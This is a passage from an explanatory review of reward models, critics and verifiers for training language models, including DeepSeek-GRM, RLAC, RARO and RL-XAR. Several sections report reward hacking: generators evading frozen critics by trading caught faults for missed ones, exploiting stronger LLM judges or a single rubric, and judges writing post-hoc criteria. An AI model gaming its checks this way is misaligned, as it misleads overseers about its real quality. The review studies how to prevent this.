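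To filter out bad evaluations, DeepSeek-GRM adds a second network, the meta reward model. It reads an evaluation, including the principles, and predicts whether the verdict is right. It is trained on earlier evaluations whose verdicts were checked against the labels. By default, only the half of the evaluations it rates highest count in the vote.

Suppose the meta reward model keeps two of these three evaluations. If it drops the third, B wins by 13 to 11. If it drops the second, perhaps because the worry about aspirin looks out of place, A wins by 15 to 12. We can inspect the principles but not the criteria the meta reward model uses to choose among them.

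### Results

Liu and colleagues report average accuracy over four sets of benchmark tests:

| How the judge reaches its verdict | Average |
|---|---|
| One evaluation, always taking the likeliest next word | 69.9 |
| One randomly sampled evaluation | 67.9 |
| Vote of 8 | 70.6 |
| Vote of 32 | 71.0 |
| Vote of 8 with the meta reward model | 72.0 |
| Vote of 32 with the meta reward model | 72.8 |

GPT-4o scored 71.3 on the same tests, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a conventional reward model more than ten times the size, scored 70.5.

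Choosing good evaluations seems to help DeepSeek-GRM more than sampling many. Voting over 32 sampled evaluations scores 3.1 points higher than using one. But a single random sample scores 2 points lower than the most likely evaluation, so the vote of 32 beats the most likely evaluation by only 1.1. Most of that gain comes from the first eight votes. The meta reward model adds another 1.8 points to the vote of 32. When it picks just one of the 32 evaluations, the score is 71.5, slightly better than the plain vote of all 32.

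On RewardBench alone, the 27-billion-parameter judge matched a 671-billion-parameter one by voting over 32 sampled judgments. With the meta reward model, a vote over eight judgments scored higher than either. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that extra computation at inference can improve a judge as much as greater size can.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without principles, the judge's score fell from 69.9 to 67.5. A vote of eight raised that version to 68.0, a gain of 0.5, compared with 0.7 for the full judge. Principles thus improve the verdicts, but there is little sign here that they make voting more useful. Skipping the rejection-sampling stage lowered the score by 1.2 points, though reinforcement learning alone still raised it from 66.1 to 68.7. Hinted sampling added 0.8 points at the end of the first stage. Removing the general instruction data, which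 is unrelated to principles, caused the largest drop, from 68.8 to 63.3 for the first-stage model.

Principles are least useful where an answer is simply right or wrong, because writing "the calculation must be correct" does not help a judge do the calculation. On tests of questions with checkable answers, DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8, while a conventional reward model that the team trained for comparison scored 66.7. On RMB, a benchmark that covers helpfulness and harmlessness, DeepSeek-GRM scored 69.0 and the conventional model scored 57.9.

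### What the judge discovers and what the labels decide

DeepSeek-GRM discovers how to word its principles, which ones to apply to a given set of answers and how much weight to give them, but the labels determine which answer is better. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes learned verifiers as a way to transfer human judgments into a reusable evaluator. On that description, the judge puts into words a standard that the labels already contain. If the labellers tended to prefer long answers, a principle that favours detail would earn +1 more often than it should.

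The labels are only a loose check on the principles, because guessing often earns a reward of +1. A judge that chose responses by length could do better than guessing, then write plausible principles to justify its choice.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, found signs of this in their own judge. It lists criteria, decides for each one whether answer A or B is better or they tie, and then names an overall winner. They tested it on comparisons with written human feedback, which another model turned into reference criteria and verdicts.

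| Training | Winner correct | Criteria match the human ones | Verdicts on matched criteria correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.75 | 30.18 | 58.62 |
| Then reward for the winner alone | 74.93 | 27.43 | 54.28 |
| Then reward for the winner and supervision of the criteria | 76.68 | 35.25 | 65.75 |

Rewarding the judge only for picking the right winner, much as Self-Principled Critique Tuning does, made it better at picking winners but worse at explaining its choices. Rising accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a judge's criteria are improving. The experiment used different models and data, so it does not prove that DeepSeek-GRM has the same fault.

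Their remedy, STEP-GRM, adds two signals during training. The first rewards the judge for agreeing with a small frozen model, which gives a verdict on one criterion at a time without seeing the judge's choice of winner. The second favors criteria that the judge becomes more likely to write after reading a good reference rubric. Without the frozen model, accuracy on single criteria dropped from 65.75 to 56.45. Without the reference rubrics, the match with human criteria fell from 35.25 to 28.76.

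Both signals come from a larger model's evaluations, filtered to those that agreed with the labels. The criteria therefore now depend on another model's opinion, though the comparison with human feedback suggests that this opinion is useful. Supervising the criteria had a smaller effect on the judge's verdicts, raising the 4-billion-parameter judge's average on RewardBench and a second benchmark from 78.3 to 79.7. Chen, Zhao and colleagues also used their 8-billion-parameter judge to rank answers for training a generator. That generator's average win rate was 48.8%, compared with 47.1% for the generator trained with the best of the other judges they tried.

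### What later judges kept

DeepSeek itself kept the written evaluation and the reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company replaced conventional reward models with a generative one for tasks that are hard to check. The generator now acts as its own judge, and training improves it in both roles with only a small set of human annotations. The training data are "rubric-guided", which leaves open whether the judge still writes its own principles or receives them with the task. Shan and Shao also find rubric-like criteria in reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, and note that developers often document such practices only in part.

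Most published successors still use labels to decide which criteria are good. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a criteria writer with GRPO and rewards it when its rubric ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. The writer is also rewarded for the rubric's quality as rated by a language model, but this reward isn't based directly on human comparisons. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* turns the filter from the preliminary experiment into a working method by applying it to training pairs, and calls it a "weak safeguard" against a model's own biases. Other systems, such as EvoLM and RACE, train criteria without outside labels.

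DeepSeek-GRM is distinctive because it writes criteria with the answers in view, but some researchers dropped this feature. In *OpenRubrics* (2025), the criteria writer receives only the prompt when it is in use, and a separate judge then compares the answers. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) makes the same split and rewards both models when the judge's verdict matches the label. Without access to the answers, the writer cannot tailor its criteria to favor one of them, and the system can store and reuse a rubric. However, the writer must again anticipate relevant details, such as aspirin, before any answers are available. The judge also depends on the rubric it receives, so some researchers train judges not to rely on bad rubrics.

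*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) goes further and trains its judge only to apply a rubric it is given. Several leading models score each answer under the rubric, and the judge earns reward for matching their median score on each criterion. This may well produce a more careful judge, but it doesn't train the judge to discover criteria.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also has the judge write its own critique, but trains it using more information than which response won. A language model measures how closely the judge's critique matches one that a person wrote. A meta reward model learns to predict that match, so that training can extend to prompts without a human critique. This meta reward model keeps learning while the judge trains, whereas the one in DeepSeek-GRM only selects votes once the judge is in use.

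*EnGRICH* (2026) also trains with human critiques and has its own version of the hint. If all of the judge's evaluations of a prompt reach the wrong verdict, the method picks one at random, shows the judge how well that evaluation met a rubric of key points, and asks for a revision. It also learns rubrics, but tests them only on the original evaluations, so that revisions a rubric helped to produce don't count in its favor.

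*Rationale Matters* (2026), which covers judges of answers about images, rewards a rubric if a second model can use it to reach the right verdict. The resulting judge scored 75.2% on a benchmark where the best earlier open model scored 73.8%. In one example, the judge trained without this reward repeated its criteria and picked the wrong answer, while the one trained with it wrote a more specific list and picked the right one. The method still relies on labels, but it makes it harder for a judge to earn reward with principles that had no part in its decision.

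## RLAC: a critic that looks for the fault most likely to be there

DeepSeek-GRM is rewarded in training for picking the right answer, regardless of the principles it wrote, whereas RLAC (reinforcement learning with adversarial critic) checks the criterion itself. A critic reads one answer and predicts its most likely fault, such as a wrong date in a biography. A validator outside both models, such as a Wikipedia search, then checks whether the fault is there. The critic earns the reward if it is, and the generator earns it if not. Mian Wu and colleagues presented the method in *RLAC* at ICLR 2026 and tested it on short biographies and computer programs.

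The critic is unusual because it writes each criterion for a single answer. For example, a criterion might be "the claim about Newton's birth year is correct" or "the code handles an empty input".

### From every criterion to the worst one

Wu and colleagues start from a strict aim: an answer is correct only if it meets every criterion. Let R(a, c) be 1 if answer a meets criterion c and 0 if it does not. The answer is correct if all these values multiply to 1. Because each value is 0 or 1, the product always equals the smallest of them:

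product of R(a, c) over all c = minimum of R(a, c) over all c

If an answer meets 19 criteria and fails one, both sides are 0. One failed criterion is therefore enough to reject an answer without checking the others. The hard part is finding the failed one, especially when the answer is a program, which can receive infinitely many inputs.

RLAC leaves this search to the critic, which reads the prompt and the answer and picks a criterion c with some probability. The generator's expected reward is the average of R(a, c) over the critic's picks. An average can't be lower than the minimum, and it equals the minimum if the critic picks a failed criterion whenever there is one. This turns the task into a two-player game, in which the generator tries to raise the average and the critic tries to lower it:

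max over generators, min over critics, of the average of R(a, c)

With an ideal critic, the best generator in this game is also the best one under a full check of every criterion.

Taking the minimum avoids a weakness of the weighted sums in the fixed-rubric experiments, where an answer that recommended aspirin for a child could make up the lost points with extras. With the minimum, one confirmed fault reduces the reward to 0, whatever extras the answer includes.

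But the argument depends on the critic being able to find the worst fault. If it finds a fault in a flawed answer only with probability p, the expected reward is 1 − p instead of 0. The generator can then raise its reward by removing the fault or by swapping it for one that the critic tends to miss. For example, if the critic always detects aspirin but never a wrong dose of paracetamol, the generator learns to leave out the aspirin, while answers with the wrong dose earn full reward.

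A perfect critic would cause a different problem early in training by failing nearly every answer, which would leave the generator with no good example to prefer over a bad one. Before any training, the smaller of the two generators made about 12 false claims in each eight-sentence biography.

### One round of training

For biographies, a training round goes as follows:

1. The generator writes ten biographies of the same person.
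2. For each biography, the critic names four claims that it thinks are false, and gives a reason and a sentence number for each.
3. The validator checks that the sentence really makes the claim, then looks the claim up in Wikipedia.
4. A biography passes if the validator confirms none of the four faults. Training pairs biographies that passed with ones that failed, and makes the generator favor those that passed.
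5. Training also pairs the critic's confirmed faults with its failed accusations against the same biography, and makes the critic favor the confirmed ones.

Without the check on the sentence in step 3, the critic could win by citing a false claim that the biography doesn't contain. The critic has no access to the Wikipedia text, so it has to predict faults from its existing knowledge.

Both updates use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on preference pairs. For a passing answer a⁺ and a failing answer a⁻, the loss is:

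loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(a⁺)/π_ref(a⁺)) − log(π(a⁻)/π_ref(a⁻)) ] )

Here π(a) is the probability the current model gives to an answer a, and π_ref(a) is the probability under a copy saved at the start of the round. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the preference. At the start of a round the two models are identical, so the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. If the current model doubles the probability of the passing answer and halves that of the failing one, the loss falls to 0.626 with β = 0.1. Wu and colleagues chose DPO for its simplicity and note that GRPO would also work.

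One example in the paper shows what the critic learns. In a biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud, the untrained critic objected to the statement that she is a prominent scholar based in the United States. The trained critic instead picked out the claim that she led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, which is false because the prayer took place in a church hall.

### What a good guess saves

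Suppose a biography makes 20 claims and 2 of them are false. Checking one claim at random takes one call to the validator and finds a fault 10% of the time. If a critic picks a false claim 40% of the time, it finds a fault four times as often, also with one call. Checking every claim always finds both faults but takes 20 calls.

With four calls, random checks find at least one fault 37% of the time. The critic would find one 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴) if its four picks were independent. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since a critic that overlooks a fault once will probably overlook it again.

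The critic is most useful when faults are rare. Before training, 38% of the smaller generator's claims were false, so a random check would have found a fault almost as often as the critic in this example. After training, only 11% of the larger generator's claims were false, so a random check would usually pick a true one.

### Results on biographies and code

Wu and colleagues used 120 people as biography subjects for training and 50 others for testing. They scored the biographies with FactScore, which splits each one into small claims and measures the share that Wikipedia supports. The table gives results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, the larger generator.

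| Training | True claims | False claims | FactScore | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | none |
| Reward model (ArmoRM) | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | none |
| Full check of every claim (FactTune-FS) | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC scored slightly higher than the full check with less than a fifth of the calls. It makes fewer calls mostly because it checks 4 claims per biography, while an eight-sentence biography contains about 30. Those four well-chosen checks still trained the generator at least as well as a full check. The count excludes the compute used to run and train the critic, which is as large as the generator.

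RLAC's lead in accuracy is less certain than its saving. The 0.022 lead in the table comes from a single comparison. Across three runs with the smaller Qwen3-4B, RLAC averaged 0.831 and the full check 0.793, with standard deviations of about 0.016. FactScore was also both the validator in training and the final test, so any systematic error in it would go unnoticed. This also favours RLAC over ArmoRM, which was used without FactScore in training.

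Models often repeat themselves when they split a sentence into claims, which may explain why a full check didn't perform best. From one sentence about the Hong Kong singer and actor Aaron Kwok, a model might extract "is a singer", "is a Hong Kong singer" and "is a renowned Hong Kong singer", and each counts separately towards the score.

Wu and colleagues also tried RLAC on descriptions of common medical conditions, again using the smaller model. RLAC reduced false claims from 3.38 to 1.67 per answer. The full check reduced them to 1.99 and needed almost seven times as many calls.

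For code, the critic writes a test input that it expects the program to get wrong. The validator runs the program and a reference solution on that input and reports a fault if the outputs differ. The training problems came without reference solutions, so a language model wrote them, and the researchers kept those that passed the dataset's own tests. These solutions may still contain mistakes, so a difference in outputs doesn't prove that the program is wrong. When GPT-4o wrote the solutions instead, the average result barely changed, from 56.6 to 56.5.

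In one problem, a function has to resize a drawing without erasing it. The untrained critic tested an empty canvas, which the faulty program handled correctly. The trained critic tested a canvas with a drawing on it and exposed the fault.

Across several coding benchmarks, RLAC raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct from 55.1 to 56.6. A method that trained on the dataset's fixed tests reached 55.9. RLAC used 2,000 problems and ran 192,000 tests, while the fixed-test method used about 22,000 problems and ran 7.86 million tests. RLAC's gain is small, and on the hard part of one benchmark the model scored slightly lower than before training.

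### Frozen and trained critics

To test whether the critic has to keep learning, Wu and colleagues froze it and trained only the generator. On code, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real fault fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%.

The share probably fell because the generator learned to get around the frozen critic's tests, which had turned into minor variations on earlier ones. It is less likely that the programs had fewer faults left to find, because the generator with the trained critic improved more and its critic still kept finding faults. The choice of critic had a small effect on the finished models. On the HumanEval benchmark, the generator started at 91.5% and reached 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained one, a difference of two problems out of 164.

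The biography results are harder to read. They come from the smaller generator:

| Critic and validator | True claims | False claims | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |
| Random verdicts from the validator | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |

The generator gets a higher FactScore with the frozen critic than with the trained one. On their project page, Wu and colleagues attribute this to "over-precision rather than genuine improvement", because the generator wrote fewer claims with the frozen critic. Compared with the untrained model, it wrote almost two fewer true claims per biography with the frozen critic and two more with the trained critic.

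However, FactScore was the researchers' own main measure, and the frozen critic also led to fewer false claims. The trained critic's generator wrote 3.81 more true claims and 1.07 more false ones, so about 78% of the extra claims were true. The extra detail may be worth the extra errors to a reader of biographies, but perhaps not to a parent asking about a drug dose. The 0.008 gap in FactScore is also well within the variation between runs.

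Both critics look only for false statements, so their criteria are narrow in this report's sense, and the generator gets no reward for telling the reader more. A biography with almost no information would pass every check, and only the instruction to write eight sentences discourages this. In the fever example, the critic could catch the aspirin but not a missing dose.

The validator's verdicts during training make a better case for the trained critic. By late in training, the claims that the frozen critic picked as faults turned out to be true about 81% of the time, compared with about 60% for the trained critic. So the frozen critic was right about 19% of the time, when about 18% of all claims in its generator's test biographies were false. It was doing hardly better than picking claims at random. The trained critic was right about 40% of the time, against 18% for random picks. (This is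 a rough comparison, because the verdicts come from training biographies and the shares of false claims from test ones.)

In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied a similar game between a model that writes code and one that writes tests. Their results suggest that much of the benefit comes from good tests, whether or not the tests keep changing. A small code writer averaged 56.95 on three benchmarks when it trained against a test writer that was also learning, 56.75 when it trained on a fixed set of tests from the finished test writer, and 56.23 when it trained on tests written by people. The fixed tests came from a model that had already learned in the game, so this differs from freezing an untrained critic.

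*Code-A1* also reports that hiding the code from the test writer lowered the code writer's score on an extended version of HumanEval from 72.69 to 68.66, which supports letting a critic like RLAC's see the answer when it writes criteria. The system also keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier programs failed and reruns them later. Without it, the same score fell to 69.66, partly because old bugs came back. RLAC keeps no such record, so its critic has to find a returning fault again.

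### Random verdicts

In the remaining experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones. The generator's FactScore fell slightly, from 0.619 to 0.607, which suggests only that the generator learned nothing useful.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) rates a checker by how far its decisions are from random guessing. One way to compute this is to subtract the share of bad answers it accepts from the share of good answers it accepts. A validator that accepts 95% of true claims and 15% of false ones scores 0.80. One that flips a coin accepts half of each and scores 0, so its preference pairs contain no information about which answer is better.

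The experiment shows that the validator has to be better than chance, but not by how much. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results for code at several error rates. With 5% false passes and 5% false failures, the trained model's score on unit tests peaked at 0.892. The peak was still 0.869 with 30% of each, and 0.781 with 50%.

RLAC may tolerate less validator error than those figures suggest, because its critic searches for claims that the validator will reject. If the validator rejects true claims that Wikipedia does not mention, the critic can win by picking them, and the generator then learns to leave them out.

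In the ablations, letting the criteria adapt helped the critic keep finding faults when Wikipedia or running code decided what counted as a fault. This doesn't show that adaptation would help if a model made that decision.

### Tasks without an outside check

Many tasks have nothing like Wikipedia or a reference solution to check against. The obvious substitute is to use another language model as the validator, but its mistakes can mislead both the generator and the critic. If the validator wrongly rejects the critic's objection to aspirin, the critic learns to stop raising it.

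In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) tried this version of RLAC on four tests of social understanding. The model had to answer questions about why people in videos act as they do (IntentQA), judge a speaker's sentiment (MOSEI), tell whether a passage is a joke (UR-FUNNY), and respect preferences that a user has stated (PrefEval). The validator, a frozen copy of the original generator, saw the video or conversation and the disputed claim, but not the answer that contained the claim.

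| Source of the training reward | IntentQA | MOSEI | UR-FUNNY | PrefEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.25 | 64.86 | 63.11 | 44.72 |
| Frozen copy judges each answer directly | 57.33 | 67.35 | 60.44 | 46.73 |
| Fixed rubrics | 55.60 | 65.03 | 64.72 | 56.45 |
| RLAC with the frozen copy as validator | 56.75 | 67.15 | 61.96 | 55.27 |
| Comparative evidence | 58.48 | 70.93 | 69.46 | 75.38 |

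RLAC did not collapse, but it lost most of its advantage. It did better than the untrained model on three tests and worse on the fourth. Asking the frozen copy whether an answer was right worked slightly better than RLAC on two tests, and fixed rubrics worked slightly better on the other two. Ong and colleagues, who report these results, propose a rival method, and they changed some of RLAC's training to limit compute, for example by training the critic on only one answer per video.

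The rival method, in the last row, uses the same frozen copy but with a different kind of question. If one answer takes "Nice job" as praise and another takes it as sarcasm, the copy writes tests that favor one reading over the other, such as whether the speaker's tone contradicts the words, and then checks the video for each. The answer with the most evidence on balance gets the reward. So a weak validator can still be useful if the questions are about things it can observe.

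Adapting the criteria also helped here. In a single run on PrefEval, the generator scored 77.77 with new tests written for its latest answers and 46.57 with the original tests, barely above the untrained model. But on MOSEI, even 12 tests combined picked the right answer only 69% of the time. Ong and colleagues warn that their method can entrench the original model's assumptions about people, since no outside labels correct them.

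*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) instead has the generator revise its answer after reading the critic's feedback, and rewards the critic if the revision improves the point it criticized. This tests whether the feedback was useful, but a model still judges the improvement, and such judges can be fooled. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter generator learned to exploit much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1.

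Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that rewards a model produces for itself are limited by what the model already knows, and that occasional outside checks can make up for this. For the fever question, an outside check could mean looking up some of the disputed doses in a drug reference or, where no reference exists, comparing the generator's answers with a pediatrician's.

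## Verifiers that learn the standard from expert examples

RLAC's critic needs a validator to confirm each fault, and there is no validator for an essay or a poem. But many fields have a large stock of expert work. A verifier can compare this work with the generator's answers and work out how they differ. The expert examples then serve as the standard, and nobody has to explain what makes them good.

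### The discriminator

The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. One network, the generator, produces images. Another, the discriminator, receives real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. The two train together, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator rates as likely to be real.

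Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, applied this to behavior, with recordings of an expert in place of real images. Let D(x) be the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, that example x came from the expert. Training adjusts the discriminator to maximize:

average of log D(x) over expert examples + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated examples

The generator receives:

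reward = −log(1 − D(x))

Suppose 80% of pediatricians' answers to the fever question name the warning signs, but only 20% of the generator's do. If the discriminator uses only this feature and receives equal numbers of answers from each source, its best estimate of the probability that a pediatrician wrote an answer is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8 when the answer names the signs and 0.2 when it doesn't. The rewards are 1.61 and 0.22, so the generator learns to name the warning signs. But the rewards would be the same if the feature were signing off with "Kind regards", because the objective doesn't measure quality.

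Ho and Ermon gave the discriminator this much freedom because some earlier methods were too restrictive. Those methods scored behavior with a weighted sum of features that researchers had chosen in advance, much like a rubric with learned weights. If no such sum explains what the expert does, a learner can match the expert on every feature and still behave differently. On Ant, a simulated walking task, two of these methods did worse than random movement. With the discriminator, the learner nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder tasks.

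### Telling experts apart by the wrong features

A discriminator that can represent any standard can also learn an accidental feature of the data. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found a severe case of this when they trained a simulated robot arm to lift a red block, using camera images and 100 demonstrations by people operating the arm. They used the true reward only for testing. It gives one point for each time step in which the block is lifted, up to 200.

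The standard discriminator worked well until the researchers put two more blocks, irrelevant to the task, on the table. The discriminator memorized where the blocks lay at the start of all 100 demonstrations, so it could separate human from robot perfectly without using any information about the lifting. The robot can't choose where the blocks start, so the reward no longer gave it a useful training signal.

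Two further tests support this explanation. The robot did much better when its training episodes began from the same block positions as the demonstrations. The discriminator also classed 25 new human demonstrations as the robot's.

Żołna and colleagues also explain why the problem grows during training. At first the robot is clumsy, and the discriminator can identify it by that alone. As the robot improves, the relevant differences shrink and the discriminator has to rely more on irrelevant ones. Its criteria are therefore most likely to become narrow when the generator is getting good.

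Their remedy, TRAIL, uses examples that can't contain any evidence of skill. In the first ten frames of an episode, neither the human nor the robot has done anything yet, so any difference between their frames must be irrelevant. If the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, training reverses its objective on them, which makes the discriminator unlearn whatever it was using to tell them apart. The table gives the best average reward in the first 12 hours of training.

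| Task | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | about 165 | about 155 |
| Lift a block, two extra blocks present | about 30 | about 180 |

Both versions also distorted the images at random, for instance by changing the brightness. Without these distortions, the score of 180 fell to about 10, so the remedy is not enough by itself.

It also requires knowing where to find examples without skill. These are easy to find in robotics, because a robot that hasn't moved yet has shown no skill, but harder to find in prose, where even the opening sentence can be good or bad. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) instead assumes that the training data come from several settings. If pediatricians at one hospital sign off with "Kind regards" and those at another don't, the sign-off is a poor guide to expertise in general.

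### A critic that compares two answers

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, bring the adversarial game to language models that reason before answering. (The "verifier" in their title is an automatic checker, or validator.) Their method, RARO, uses one model as both generator and critic. A round of training goes like this:

1. The generator writes 16 answers to a question that an expert has also answered.
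2. The critic sees each answer beside the expert's, without being told which is which. It reasons in writing, then picks the expert's answer or declares a tie.
3. GRPO updates the model in both roles. Half of the critic's practice pairs come from the current round and half from a store of all earlier answers.

The rewards for mathematics are:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Generator's reward |
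|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the generator's answer | 0 | 1 |

A critic earns 0.5 on average by guessing, so it does better to declare a tie unless it is more than 55% sure. The tie option matters late in training, when the answers are often equally good and a forced choice would give the generator a random reward. After about 150 steps, the critic declared a tie roughly 70% of the time.

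Cai and colleagues removed the stabilizing measures one at a time from the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 41.3% on mathematics with all of them. Removing the store of earlier answers lowered accuracy the most, to 35.4%. The generator kept returning to old tricks that the critic no longer recognized, until the critic called everything a tie. (The "Mistake Book" in *Code-A1* guards against a similar problem.) Without written reasoning, the critic also always declared a tie, and accuracy fell to 35.9%. Accuracy was 36.9% when the critic judged each answer on its own and 38.6% when it couldn't declare a tie. Using separate models for the two roles gave 39.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

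The experiments used three tasks, which were Countdown, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24; DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems; and poetry writing. The poetry figures are the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to a published one.

| Task and model size | Before training | Plain imitation | RARO | Training with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
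| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7B | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | not possible |

On DeepMath, RARO achieved 55–60% of the improvement that a checker gives, although its critic wasn't given correctness as the criterion. This is good evidence that a verifier can recover a real standard from examples. DeepMath is a favorable case, though, because the expert answer to each problem is just the correct final result. Two answers that disagree can hardly both be right, and there is little else for the critic to compare.

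Poems can differ in many ways, and the critic was less stable when judging them. The generator's and critic's rewards swung back and forth during training. Cai and colleagues report that the critic may prefer very different answers at different stages of training (criteria drift). They could not reduce its preferences to a stable rubric, even though it explains each verdict.

Another experiment suggests that the poetry critic had learned less about quality. After training, the critic can choose the best of several new answers in a knockout tournament. In mathematics, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 57.5% to 68.4%. In poetry, the win rate of the same-sized model stayed at 25.0%, though a smaller model's rose from 17.2% to 21.9%. GPT-5's judgements of poetry are also uncertain, so the weaker poetry results may not be due to the critic alone.

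### Putting the difference into words

A verifier that states its criteria is easier to inspect. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2025), in *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement*, have the model itself describe what separates its answer from a better one. The model writes a first answer, reads a reference answer, and proposes principles that would improve its attempt. It then rewrites the answer under each principle, this time without the reference in view. A principle counts only if the rewrite is closer to the reference:

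weight = similarity(rewrite, reference) − similarity(first answer, reference), or 0 if this is negative

Suppose the first answer to the fever question has a similarity of 0.60 to the pediatrician's. If the principle "name the warning signs" leads to a rewrite at 0.72, its weight is the gain, 0.12. "Sound more reassuring" gets a weight of 0 if its rewrite scores 0.58, because the similarity fell. Ramji and colleagues train the model on the successful rewrites and their principles, and group the thousands of principles into a short constitution. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters improved their win rates by 8 to 10 points on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness.

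This test is stricter than asking whether a criterion separates two answers, because following the principle has to help. "Be written by a pediatrician" would perfectly separate a pediatrician's answer from a model's, but the model can't act on it. The test's weakness is its similarity measure, since a rewrite can move closer to the reference by copying its tone or layout, and a principle can contain some of the reference's wording.

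### Judges that prefer machine prose

Researchers at Meta changed the criteria for a more basic reason: ordinary judges rated expert writing below a model's. They announced the work, *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), in September 2026 and published the full report in October. They removed one section, such as the abstract or the conclusion, from published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 served as both writers and judges. As judges, they chose the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing. When they used a rubric GPT-5.6 had written for the paper, the machine-written section scored higher every time.

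These figures show that the judges are wrong only if the originals really are better. Li and colleagues assume they are because they chose good papers, and other studies make that assumption more plausible. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but a model judging the same kind of reviews rated the human ones 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's 2,490, on the Elo scale used in chess. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored AI-generated hypotheses at 6.67 for novelty and scientists' own at 4.36, a gap that the study's 25,139 expert ratings do not support.

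Li and colleagues' method, RL-XAR, searches for criteria that score the expert's version above the machine's. It edits the instructions that tell a criteria writer how to produce a rubric for any given paper, rather than the rubrics themselves. The criteria writer sees the rest of the paper but neither version of the missing section, and a judge scores both versions against the rubric. Another model, Kimi K2.6, then reads the instructions, the average gap between the expert and machine scores, and the cases where the machine won. It revises the instructions to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". A length limit keeps it from adding more and more requirements.

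The search used only 13 papers, eight for revising the instructions and five for checking them. On those five, the gap between the experts' and the machine's scores began at −4.2 points, in the machine's favor, and peaked at +2.76 after five revisions. Most of the change came from the machine's scores, which fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the experts' rose from 3.4 to 5.0.

The criteria changed in a sensible direction. The first rubrics were long checklists of the paper's claims and results, so they rewarded sections that retold the whole paper and penalized experts for deliberate omissions. They resemble the medical rubrics of Mahmoud and colleagues in this respect. The later rubrics reward sections that are concise and keep to their purpose.

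### How the trained writer did

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO on 2,244 sections from 561 papers. After the first round, they searched again for criteria that separated experts from the trained model, then trained on both sets of rubrics. They built a third set after the second round and used it only for testing. GPT-5.6 judged the results in the table, with the experts' score set to 10.

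| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude 5.5 Opus | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

After one round of training, the generator outscored the experts on the first set of rubrics but scored worse than before on the second set. A generator can exploit a single discovered rubric as easily as a fixed one, so it took the second round of training to reverse the decline.

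The second rubrics are also narrow. Eight of the ten models in the full comparison, including Qwen before any training, scored above the experts on them. The rubrics came from a search for flaws in one model after its first round, so they measure little of what makes writing good in general.

Li and colleagues rank each writer by its lowest score, which puts their model first with 9.6, ahead of Claude 5.5 Opus with 9.4. But Claude's lowest score comes from the first rubrics, which their model had trained on. On the third rubrics, which neither model had trained on, the two tie. Their model's rise from 8.4 to 9.6 on the third rubrics is the table's best evidence of real improvement, because those rubrics came from a search for faults in the trained model.

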